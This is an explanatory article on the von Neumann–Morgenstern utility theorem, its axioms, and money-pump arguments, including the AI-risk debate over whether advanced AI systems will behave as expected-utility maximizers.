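# The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem and coherence arguments about AI

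## What the theorem says and where it stops

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when the consequences are uncertain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published it in the 1940s in their founding book on game theory. The theorem says that if an agent's preferences over gambles with known odds satisfy four conditions, called axioms, the agent chooses as if it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and always took the gamble with the highest average, weighted by the odds. Economists use the theorem to measure how strongly people want things. Since about 2007, writers on AI risk have also used it to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that such systems will satisfy the axioms and will therefore act as maximizers of something. Whether that follows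 depends in part on how much the axioms require of an agent and how little satisfying them may tell us about its behavior.

### The four axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The notation X ≽ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, and X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent, so that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries. The agent cares only about the final probabilities, so it is indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the simple lottery you get by multiplying the probabilities out.

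- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p at which Y ∼ pX + (1 − p)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs lesser differences.

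Completeness and transitivity rank all the options from worst to best. For a finite set of options, that is enough to number them, but averages of the numbers are meaningful only once independence and continuity fix the spacing between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the top option as 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

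Independence is also the axiom that people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard case in 1953. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. The first choice is between $2,400 for sure and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. The second is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. But the two choices differ only in what the same 66 tickets pay, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Independence requires ignoring those tickets, and the choices are then identical, so no assignment of utilities fits both answers.

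One defense of the common answers is that winning nothing feels worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain. The philosopher John Broome would include that regret in the description of the outcome, so the answers would no longer violate independence. But the same change can remove any violation, and an axiom that no behavior could violate would have no content.

### Building the utility function

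Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let the best, b, have utility u(b) = 1 and the worst, w, have utility u(w) = 0. Independence implies that if two lotteries involve only b and w, the one with the greater chance of b is better, because they differ only in a portion of probability that one assigns to b and the other to w.

Take an outcome x that the agent ranks between w and b. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for sure and a gamble that gives b with probability p and w otherwise. Only one p works, because the agent always prefers a higher chance of b. Let u(x) be that p.

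Now suppose a lottery yields x₁ with probability q₁, x₂ with probability q₂, and so on. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing x₁ with its matching gamble between b and w. The same goes for every other outcome, so the whole lottery can be reduced to a gamble between b and w. The total chance of b is then q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + …, which is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent prefers a greater chance of b, so it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse is easy to check, since anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. A theorem showing that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when they can be described as maximizing some quantity is called a representation theorem.

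For example, an agent might like a holiday best and an evening at home least, and be indifferent between a concert and a 0.6 chance of the holiday, with the evening at home otherwise. If the holiday has utility 1 and the evening at home has utility 0, the concert has utility 0.6. A coin flip between the concert and the holiday gives the agent the holiday half the time and something as good as a 0.6 chance of it the other half, so its utility is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the agent obeys the axioms, it will trade the coin flip for a 0.85 chance of the holiday but not for a 0.75 chance.

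The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we assign 10 to the evening at home and 60 to the holiday, the concert gets 40, the coin flip gets 50, and every choice stays the same. Any two utility functions for the same preferences are related as Celsius and Fahrenheit are, by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. This preserves ratios of differences, so the step from home to concert is one and a half times the step from concert to holiday on every admissible scale. But calling the holiday twice as good as the concert is meaningless, and so is adding one agent's utilities to another's. Two travelers can have identical preferences over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, including gambles among them, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

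The theorem starts from preferences among lotteries and derives utilities that summarize them, rather than advising an agent to value each outcome and then maximize the average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate." Someone who refuses to stake $1,000 of savings on a 20% chance of $10,000 turns down a gamble with an average payout of $2,000, but violates none of the axioms, because their utility for money isn't proportional to the amount. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, either. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, maximizing expected utility is a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, and an agent can meet it without having the concept.

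In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) puts the two-way form of such theorems to practical use for language models. Because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, a model whose answers satisfy them all cannot fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers. But Andrews stresses that a model could pass with terrible beliefs and terrible goals, since the axioms do not restrict which objective it maximizes. This limits what the axioms can predict about AI, because even a system that satisfied all of them could have almost any utility function.

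### Where the theorem came from, and its relatives

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people judge gambles by their average utility instead of their average payout, and that an extra coin is worth less to the rich than to the poor. He took the utility for granted and gave no deeper reason why its average should guide choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied such a reason in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, stating their axioms in 1944 and adding the proof in the second edition of 1947.

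Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. They grouped together all the lotteries between which an agent is indifferent, treated each group as a single object, and wrote rules for mixing these objects. Such mixing makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes the mixture's value, which is the core of independence. Around 1950, Jacob Marschak, John Nash and Paul Samuelson stated the condition explicitly. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud showed where von Neumann and Morgenstern had implicitly assumed it in their treatment of indifference.

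The 1944 theory also takes the probabilities as given, as Fishburn notes in a review of later theories. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. But it requires the agent to rank every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including absurd ones, such as an act that leads to "drinking lemonade in hot weather" if the weather is cold.

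Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoided the absurd acts by having the agent rank propositions, including its own actions, which also allows actions to affect how likely the states are. Their theorem assumes that propositions can be divided endlessly into more specific ones. It does not uniquely determine the agent's beliefs, because two probability functions can fit the same preferences and still disagree about which of two events is more likely.

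The complete class theorem, which grew out of Abraham Wald's work in statistics, concerns policies for acting on observations. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. In finite problems, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. Of all these results, this one comes closest to tying expected utility to the avoidance of loss. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, and Savage, Jeffrey and Bolker also assume completeness, so none of these results applies to an agent with incomplete preferences.

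### Doing without continuity

Continuity excludes some recognizable attitudes. Many people say that no probability of death, however small, would be worth accepting for $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing a street carries some chance of death. Andrews observes that conditions of this kind have no content for a finite collection of options, so no finite record of choices could reveal a violation.

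That reply is evidence that most people don't have this attitude, but it doesn't show that the attitude is incoherent. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Maggie, who would rather go to the park than stay home but finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park. Offered two lotteries, she takes the one with the greater chance of the aquarium, and she considers the chance of the park only if those chances are exactly equal. Her preferences violate continuity because no chance of the aquarium, with home otherwise, makes her indifferent between that lottery and a certain trip to the park. She prefers any positive chance to the park, and a zero chance means staying home, which she likes less than the park. Her preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

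These preferences are called lexicographic because they work like the ordering of words in a dictionary. Representing them takes an ordered list of numbers for each outcome rather than a single number. Maggie's list has two entries, one for the aquarium and one for the park. To compare gambles, she averages each entry separately, then compares the first averages and moves to the second only if the first are tied. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that, even without continuity, any agent that satisfies the other three axioms maximizes an ordered list of expected utilities.

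Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel defend lexicographic utility as a way to make the precautionary principle exact, with avoiding catastrophe as the top priority. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that when the harm comes in degrees, the theory becomes hypersensitive to trivial differences in harm. Moral rules that nothing may outweigh face a similar difficulty. If avoiding the death of an innocent person always comes first, the rule governs nearly every decision, because nearly every action carries some small chance of killing someone.

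Dropping continuity weakens the argument about AI less than dropping any of the other axioms. An agent without it still maximizes, but it works through a ranked list of utilities, considering a lower entry only when those above it are exactly tied. It may even look more single-minded than an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

### Unbounded utility

A harder problem arises when utilities have no upper limit and a single lottery can have infinitely many outcomes. The classic case is the St Petersburg lottery. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on flip n, the player receives a prize with utility 2ⁿ. The chance of stopping on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible stopping point adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. Bernoulli considered the version with money prizes, where his assumption of diminishing marginal utility of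 wealth makes the expected utility finite. His solution doesn't work here because the prizes are already measured in utility.

Continuity fails for the St Petersburg lottery. Let S be that lottery, z an outcome with utility 0 and x one with utility 5. Then S ≻ x ≻ z, so continuity requires some probability p at which a p chance of S, with z otherwise, is exactly as good as x. No such p exists. If p is 0, the agent gets z, which is worse than x. Suppose instead that p is one in a million. A shortened game that stops after six million flips, paying z if heads hasn't come up by then, has an expected utility of six million. A one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 6, which already beats x, and the full game is better still. The same argument works for any positive p, however small, if the shortened game is long enough.

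Russell and Isaacs show that giving S an infinite value, as Maggie's case might suggest doing, doesn't work. S is better than each of its prizes, since it is worth more than any finite amount. But S always pays a finite prize, so anything better than all the finite prizes is better than S. No value therefore fits S, even on a scale that includes infinite numbers.

Russell and Isaacs then extend independence to infinite mixtures, and call the result countable independence. If each lottery in one infinite series is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then a mixture of the first series should be at least as good as a mixture of the second in the same proportions, and strictly better if any lottery with positive probability is strictly better than its counterpart. The St Petersburg lottery is a mixture of its own prizes and also, trivially, a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself.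 Since it is better than every one of its prizes, countable independence implies that it is better than itself.

Violating countable independence can lose a person money. Suppose Lin values money without limit and holds a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game plus $100, and Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own is still unresolved, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer, and she would have done the same whatever finite amount the other ticket had paid. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts ordinary independence because violating it leads to losses like this has the same reason to accept the countable version. They prove that, given completeness and transitivity, countable independence holds exactly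 when ordered lists of bounded utilities represent the preferences. Some things may then be infinitely better than others, but there cannot be an endless ascent of ever-greater goods.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar impossibility result without assuming completeness, or even that a utility function exists. Suppose there is a baseline outcome and an infinite series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that the agent prefers a coin flip between the baseline and the next prize to getting the current prize for sure. Consider a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the baseline, 1/3 of the first prize, 1/6 of the second, 1/12 of the third, and so on. Now replace the baseline with the first prize, and each prize with a coin flip between the baseline and the next prize. Each replacement is an improvement, but the new probabilities add up to the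 original lottery. If improving every part of a mixture improves the whole, the agent prefers this lottery to itself.

The argument needs lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, so the obvious way to avoid it is to forbid them. Christiano doubts that much of unbounded utility would remain. If a child may face infinitely many possible decisions, the parents' choice of how to raise that child is already a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. Others keep unbounded utility and revise the principles. The post *Utility need not be bounded* loosens Savage's axioms so that they admit every preference order they did before, plus some with unbounded utility. In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), the philosopher Zachary Goodsell, who also wrote the dissertation *Unbounded Utility* (2023), treats the paradoxes as a reason to reexamine the most basic principles linking probability and value. He argues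 that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Given the results above, any such theory has to restrict the lotteries it ranks or give up some principle about infinite mixtures that seems harmless in the finite case.

Bounding utility avoids all of this but has an odd implication, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate with an example. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of good life. They may trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then trade that for 99.9% of the previous chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the person has about a 2 in 10²² chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once. Accepting every trade leads to what Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, calls Fanaticism: for every good outcome, there is a tiny chance of some enormous good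 that is better still. Bounded utility stops the trading, but at an odd point. If immediate death has utility 0 and no outcome has utility above 1, then once the prize's utility exceeds 0.999, no extension of life can make up for losing a thousandth of the chance of getting it.

The philosopher Vann McGee found a stranger consequence of bounded utility: a person should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness would start far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs find that preference weird too, and after proving their theorem they admit that they are not sure what to think.

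## Money pumps and the prediction that AI will maximize expected utility

The theorem describes how an agent behaves if it satisfies the axioms, but gives no reason why it should satisfy them. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the theorem contains nothing about loss or exploitation. The best-known reason for obeying the axioms comes from the money pump, a series of trades, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept.

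### Paying to go in a circle

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, imagines a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The diner then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice, a penny poorer. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have avoided the loss, so the argument doesn't establish which topping the diner should like best.

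Inconsistent exchange rates have the same effect. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she values oranges.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of this kind in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells it with a new professor who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original offer to the associate professorship. A dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the professor has the first contract back and is $60 poorer. It isn't clear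 that the 1955 example was meant to show exploitation, and its point may only have been that such a person would regret any choice among the three.

A diner who knows which offers are coming can escape the money pump in Yudkowsky's version. At the last offer the diner would trade onion for mushroom, so accepting the onion means ending up with mushroom. Refusing it means keeping the pineapple, which the diner likes better than mushroom. So the diner pays a penny for the pineapple, turns down the onion, and ends up with a better slice. Decision theorists use the term backward induction for reasoning like this, from the last choice back to the first.

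But an exploiter can rearrange the offers so that the request for money comes first, as in a version that Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. In the pizza example, the diner holds the mushroom slice and a seller offers to go away for a penny. If the diner refuses, the seller will offer onion for the mushroom, and if the diner refuses that too, pineapple for the mushroom. The diner would accept the last offer, preferring pineapple to mushroom. Refusing the onion would therefore lead to pineapple, and the diner prefers onion to pineapple, so the diner would take the onion. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to onion, and the diner prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny. So the diner pays, although the diner could have kept the mushroom slice for free by refusing every offer.

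This pump works even on a diner who knows the whole sequence in advance, which matters because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality. The argument also depends on the assumption that the diner considers only the options still open at each point, and most attempts to escape money pumps challenge this assumption.

### A pump for every axiom, almost

Gustafsson tries to defend all four axioms with money pumps. His argument for completeness uses none of the other axioms. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes the other three. If the argument for completeness fails, the full case for expected utility fails, but parts of it still hold. The pump against strict cycles like the diner's doesn't need completeness. Neither does the pump for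 a weaker form of independence, which forbids only reversals, such as preferring X to Y but preferring a 10% chance of Y to a 10% chance of X when the other 90% is the same.

For continuity, Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump. Someone who wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for $10 will also pay the same fixed sum to remove a chance of death whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The payment does reduce the risk of death, so it isn't a sure loss. To call it irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle against paying a fixed price for a change that is arbitrarily unlikely to matter, and he concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the rule against paying for nothing. A cleverer money pump can't remove the need for such a principle, because some preferences that violate only continuity never lead to a sure loss.

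Some critics say that money pumps prove too much, because people with ordinary preferences can be exploited too. In one example, a stranger makes you an endless series of offers, each of more money than the last. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must return all the money and pay a penalty. Someone with ordinary preferences seems bound to accept each offer and lose. Gustafsson answers that if you expect to accept all the later offers, you should refuse the first, so rationality can't require accepting them all. But wherever you stop, accepting one more offer would have earned you more, so even an expected-utility maximizer has to pass up a sure gain. Gustafsson therefore counts a loss as a sign of irrationality only when you pay for something you could have kept for free. Yudkowsky's broader test rules out any dominated strategy, and every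 agent fails it in this case.

### From rational agents to advanced AI

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied this reasoning to machines in 2007. His example was a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. A machine that could inspect and rewrite itself, he argued, would have reason to repair such a fault. Yudkowsky developed the idea into what people now call the coherence argument:

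1. An agent that violates the axioms is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, or at least none that humans can detect.
3. So advanced AI will appear to satisfy the axioms.
4. By the theorem, it will then look to us as if it maximizes expected utility.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay for the explanatory website Arbital, where another page, *Coherence theorems*, says the pizza example suggests that "we might be able to prove" the first premise. Yudkowsky says that a large family of theorems points the same way, but he adds in a footnote that his own demonstrations are only intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist. For the real argument he refers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which assumes completeness.

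The second premise is that strong pressure to perform well tends to remove the failures of coherence that people could notice. Yudkowsky argues for it in a companion essay, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He doesn't expect full coherence, because it usually takes too much computation. But if humans can't detect an AI's circular preferences, they may as well predict its behavior as if its preferences were consistent.

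This is a forecast, whereas Gustafsson's arguments are about what rationality requires. He holds that rationality can't depend on luck, so if some possible situation would turn you into a money pump, your preferences are faulty even if you will never be in it. But a forecast about AI has to consider which losses actually happen, because training and competition can only penalize those. If an AI has circular preferences among three things, but nobody offers it those things in an order that exploits them, it will do as well as an AI without circular preferences. And an AI that does meet a money pump might fix the one preference that is costing it money and leave thousands of other inconsistencies alone.

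Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects two premises of the prediction that AI will maximize expected utility: that violating any axiom makes an agent exploitable, and that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable. The first premise fails for the continuity axiom. Bales imagines an AI built to promote wellbeing that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of such suffering, however small, but that doesn't make it easy to cheat. If a swindler promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

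The argument for the second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI capable, that they will keep the most capable systems and discard the rest, and that being exploitable makes a system less capable. Bales doesn't think this establishes that advanced AI will be unexploitable. The argument does seem to support a weaker conclusion, that developers and competitors will weed out the costly and frequent failures. Bales also leaves room for more modest versions of the argument, including one that drops continuity and one that keeps it as a simplifying assumption.

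### Paying twice for the same million

Independence is harder to defend than the ban on cycles, because many people who violate it see nothing wrong with their choices. For example, an agent might prefer $1 million for sure to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Mixing each option in the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing gives the second pair, since 10/11 of 11% is 10%. Independence therefore requires the agent to rank both pairs the same way.

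Now suppose the agent holds a ticket with an 11% chance of winning $1 million in a drawing. Before the drawing, a dealer offers to change the prize to a 10/11 chance of $5 million for a fee of $100. The agent pays because it prefers the resulting 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the ticket wins, the agent holds a 10/11 chance of $5 million but would rather have $1 million for sure, so it pays the dealer another $100 to change the prize back. Compared with making no trades, the agent loses $100 if the ticket loses and $200 if it wins. Yudkowsky tells a similar story with a switch, a coin flip and two pennies.

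Allais's own choices are slightly different. In the version with these prizes, the first choice is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. You can take the sure million in that choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second without preferring a sure million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson has a pump for this pattern too. Suppose a coin flip will give you an 11% chance of $1 million on heads and the three-part gamble on tails. On heads you would pay to swap for the 10% chance of $5 million, and on tails you would pay to swap for the sure million. But before the flip, you have a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. If you foresee the swaps, you will pay a smaller fee in advance so that the dealer never offers them.

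### The ways out and what they cost

An agent with foresight avoids paying twice, because it won't pay to change the prize if it knows it will change it back after a win. But the dealer can still take its money another way. Suppose the agent already holds the 10% chance of $5 million and knows that, if its ticket wins the drawing, the dealer will offer it $1 million for sure instead, and it will accept. Its ticket then amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million, which it likes less than the 10% chance of $5 million, so it will pay $100 now to have the later offer canceled. It could keep the 10% chance for free by refusing the offer when it comes, but it knows it wouldn't refuse. Gustafsson's money pump for independence takes this form.

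In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a remedy he called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. It keeps the 10% chance of $5 million, and if the ticket wins, it turns down the sure million, so the dealer never collects a fee. But the agent has to refuse an option that it would accept if it had made no plan.

Gustafsson objects that if the agent still prefers the million at that moment, it is acting against its own preferences. If it has come to prefer the gamble, it avoids the money pump by giving up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. The agent might instead have made itself unable to change course, but that option wasn't part of the original problem, and a dealer could make it expensive. These are strong objections to resolute choice as an account of rationality. They matter less for predicting AI, because an engineer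 might build a system that sticks to its plans, and that system would keep its money whether or not its preferences were rational.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent shouldn't judge each choice afresh, as if the possibilities that didn't come about had never existed. On this view, an agent whose ticket has won may reasonably keep the gamble because it has already run an 89% risk of getting nothing. Machina's best-known example is a mother with two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to either child. The coin comes up for Abigail. If the mother judged the situation afresh, she would want to flip again after every flip. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance. Gustafsson replies that getting a treat fairly and getting it unfairly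 are different outcomes, so the mother can satisfy independence. This seems right about the mother, but it is harder to identify a corresponding difference for the ticket holder, who cares only about money.

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a theory of why someone might have such preferences to begin with. Number a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting xₖ or something better. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is

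u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, the agent gives extra weight to worse outcomes.

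For example, let r(p) = p/(2 − p), and let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 1.15. The agent prefers a sure $1 million, worth 1, to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth 5/6 × 1.15, or about 0.96. But it prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, worth about 0.061, to an 11% chance of $1 million, worth about 0.058. These are the preferences that the dealer exploited. In a single choice, Buchak's agent never prefers one gamble to another that gives it a better chance of reaching every level of utility. It can be exploited only over a series of choices, and to avoid that it needs foresight or resolve and has to accept the drawbacks.

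Peter Hammond's 1988 argument for independence explains why these costs recur. Hammond assumes that an agent carries out the plans it makes, and that its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. An agent whose ticket has won therefore chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million just as it would if there had never been a drawing. Since it carries out its plans, it must have planned to make that choice. The ticket had an 11% chance of winning, so choosing a plan before the drawing means choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The agent must therefore rank the two pairs of options the same way. The losing tickets could have paid anything, so the same reasoning gives independence in general.

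An agent that violates independence has to give up one of Hammond's assumptions. McClennen and Machina give up the second. An agent with foresight keeps the second, but can't follow the plan it most prefers. The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that the money pump relies on two standards, doing what you most prefer now and doing well by the preferences you started with. Each is plausible, but an agent that violates independence can't always meet both. Gustafsson replies that expected-utility maximizers never face this conflict, so the agent's preferences are at fault. Thoma's objection has force if an agent needs to meet only one of the standards to be rational, and the money pump doesn't establish whether one is enough.

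### Preferring the coin flip

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, rejects independence for the sake of fairness. He considers an agent made up of several parties with different utility functions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is "geometrically rational", in his term, if it ranks lotteries by the geometric average of the parties' expected utilities. For two equally weighted parties, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. Suppose one option gives the first party 1 and the second 0, and another option does the reverse. Both options score 0. A coin flip between them gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 0.5, and the agent strictly prefers it to either option. An expected-utility maximizer can't strictly prefer the coin flip to both options, because the flip's expected utility is the average of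 theirs and so can't be greater than both.

In Garrabrant's longer example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob cares more, so with only those two options they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. With the job, he would like California far better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case.

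Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 to Alice, and 0.2, 0.5 and 1 to Bob. Atlanta alone scores about 0.35 and Boston alone about 0.45. With the 80% chance of California, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.61 and the plan with Boston scores 0.60. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their order, which violates independence.

Suppose Bob doesn't get the job and someone offers to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they still take into account the futures in which Bob got the job. This makes them resolute in McClennen's sense. A geometrically rational agent needs to be resolute, because otherwise an agent that prefers a coin flip to either result would pay for another flip as soon as the coin landed. One objection is that Bob could take Boston and compensate Alice, which could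 leave both better off. Garrabrant replies that some decisions are too big for one party to compensate the other.

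## Whether agents with incomplete preferences lose out

Most of Gustafsson's money pumps assume completeness, so much of the case for expected utility depends on what happens to an agent that can't rank all its options. Training and competition may push AI systems toward complete preferences if such an agent keeps losing things it values. But if it can avoid these losses, there is much less support for the prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

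### Telling a gap from a tie

If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either one will make you prefer it. But you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. In that case you have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better. Completeness rules out preferential gaps because it allows only preference and indifference.

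A single forced choice reveals little about whether an agent's preferences are complete, though people sometimes defend completeness by saying that an agent always ends up choosing something. You could pick between the egg and the album at random whether you were indifferent between them or unable to compare them. To tell which, an observer would have to improve one option and see whether your choices change. Comparisons can also stay unresolved for ordinary reasons. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists obscure or indistinct options and calculations that take too long or cost too much.

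Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always say which of two things they prefer. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and doubted that rationality requires it. He showed that an agent with incomplete preferences still has a weaker kind of utility function if it satisfies suitable versions of the other axioms. This function gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but it can also give X a higher expected utility when the agent has no preference. For example, it has to assign numbers to the egg and the album, and one number may be higher even though you prefer neither. Nobody could therefore work out your preferences from the function alone.

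Later economists solved this problem by using a set of utility functions. In this multi-utility form, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. The consumer has a preferential gap between keeping their current fruit and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping it and trading two apples for four oranges. Two utility functions are enough to represent this, one that values an apple at 1 and an orange at 3, and another that does the reverse. The first trade is worth 4 − 6 = −2 on one function and 12 − 2 = 10 on the other. Because the functions disagree, the consumer has a gap between making the trade and keeping their fruit.

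### Swapping the egg for the album

An agent with incomplete preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose you have an egg, and someone offers to trade you an album for it. You have no preference between the two, so you might accept. The same person then offers to return the egg if you give back the album and pay a dollar. You have no preference between those options either, so you might accept again. You would then have the egg but be a dollar poorer than if you had refused both trades.

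Thornley discusses this pump in *There are no coherence theorems*. He defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit expected-utility maximization. None of the theorems that writers on AI risk cite meets this definition. The representation theorems don't mention dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness. Dutch book arguments do show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But these arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs. Cox's theorem, another common citation, also concerns only belief.

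The money pump works only if you make two choices that your preferences allow but don't require. Thornley therefore suggests never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If you have given up the egg for the album, you keep the album when someone offers you the egg minus a dollar. Keeping it doesn't leave you with something you like less, since you didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

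Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two things worse than A would have taken A.

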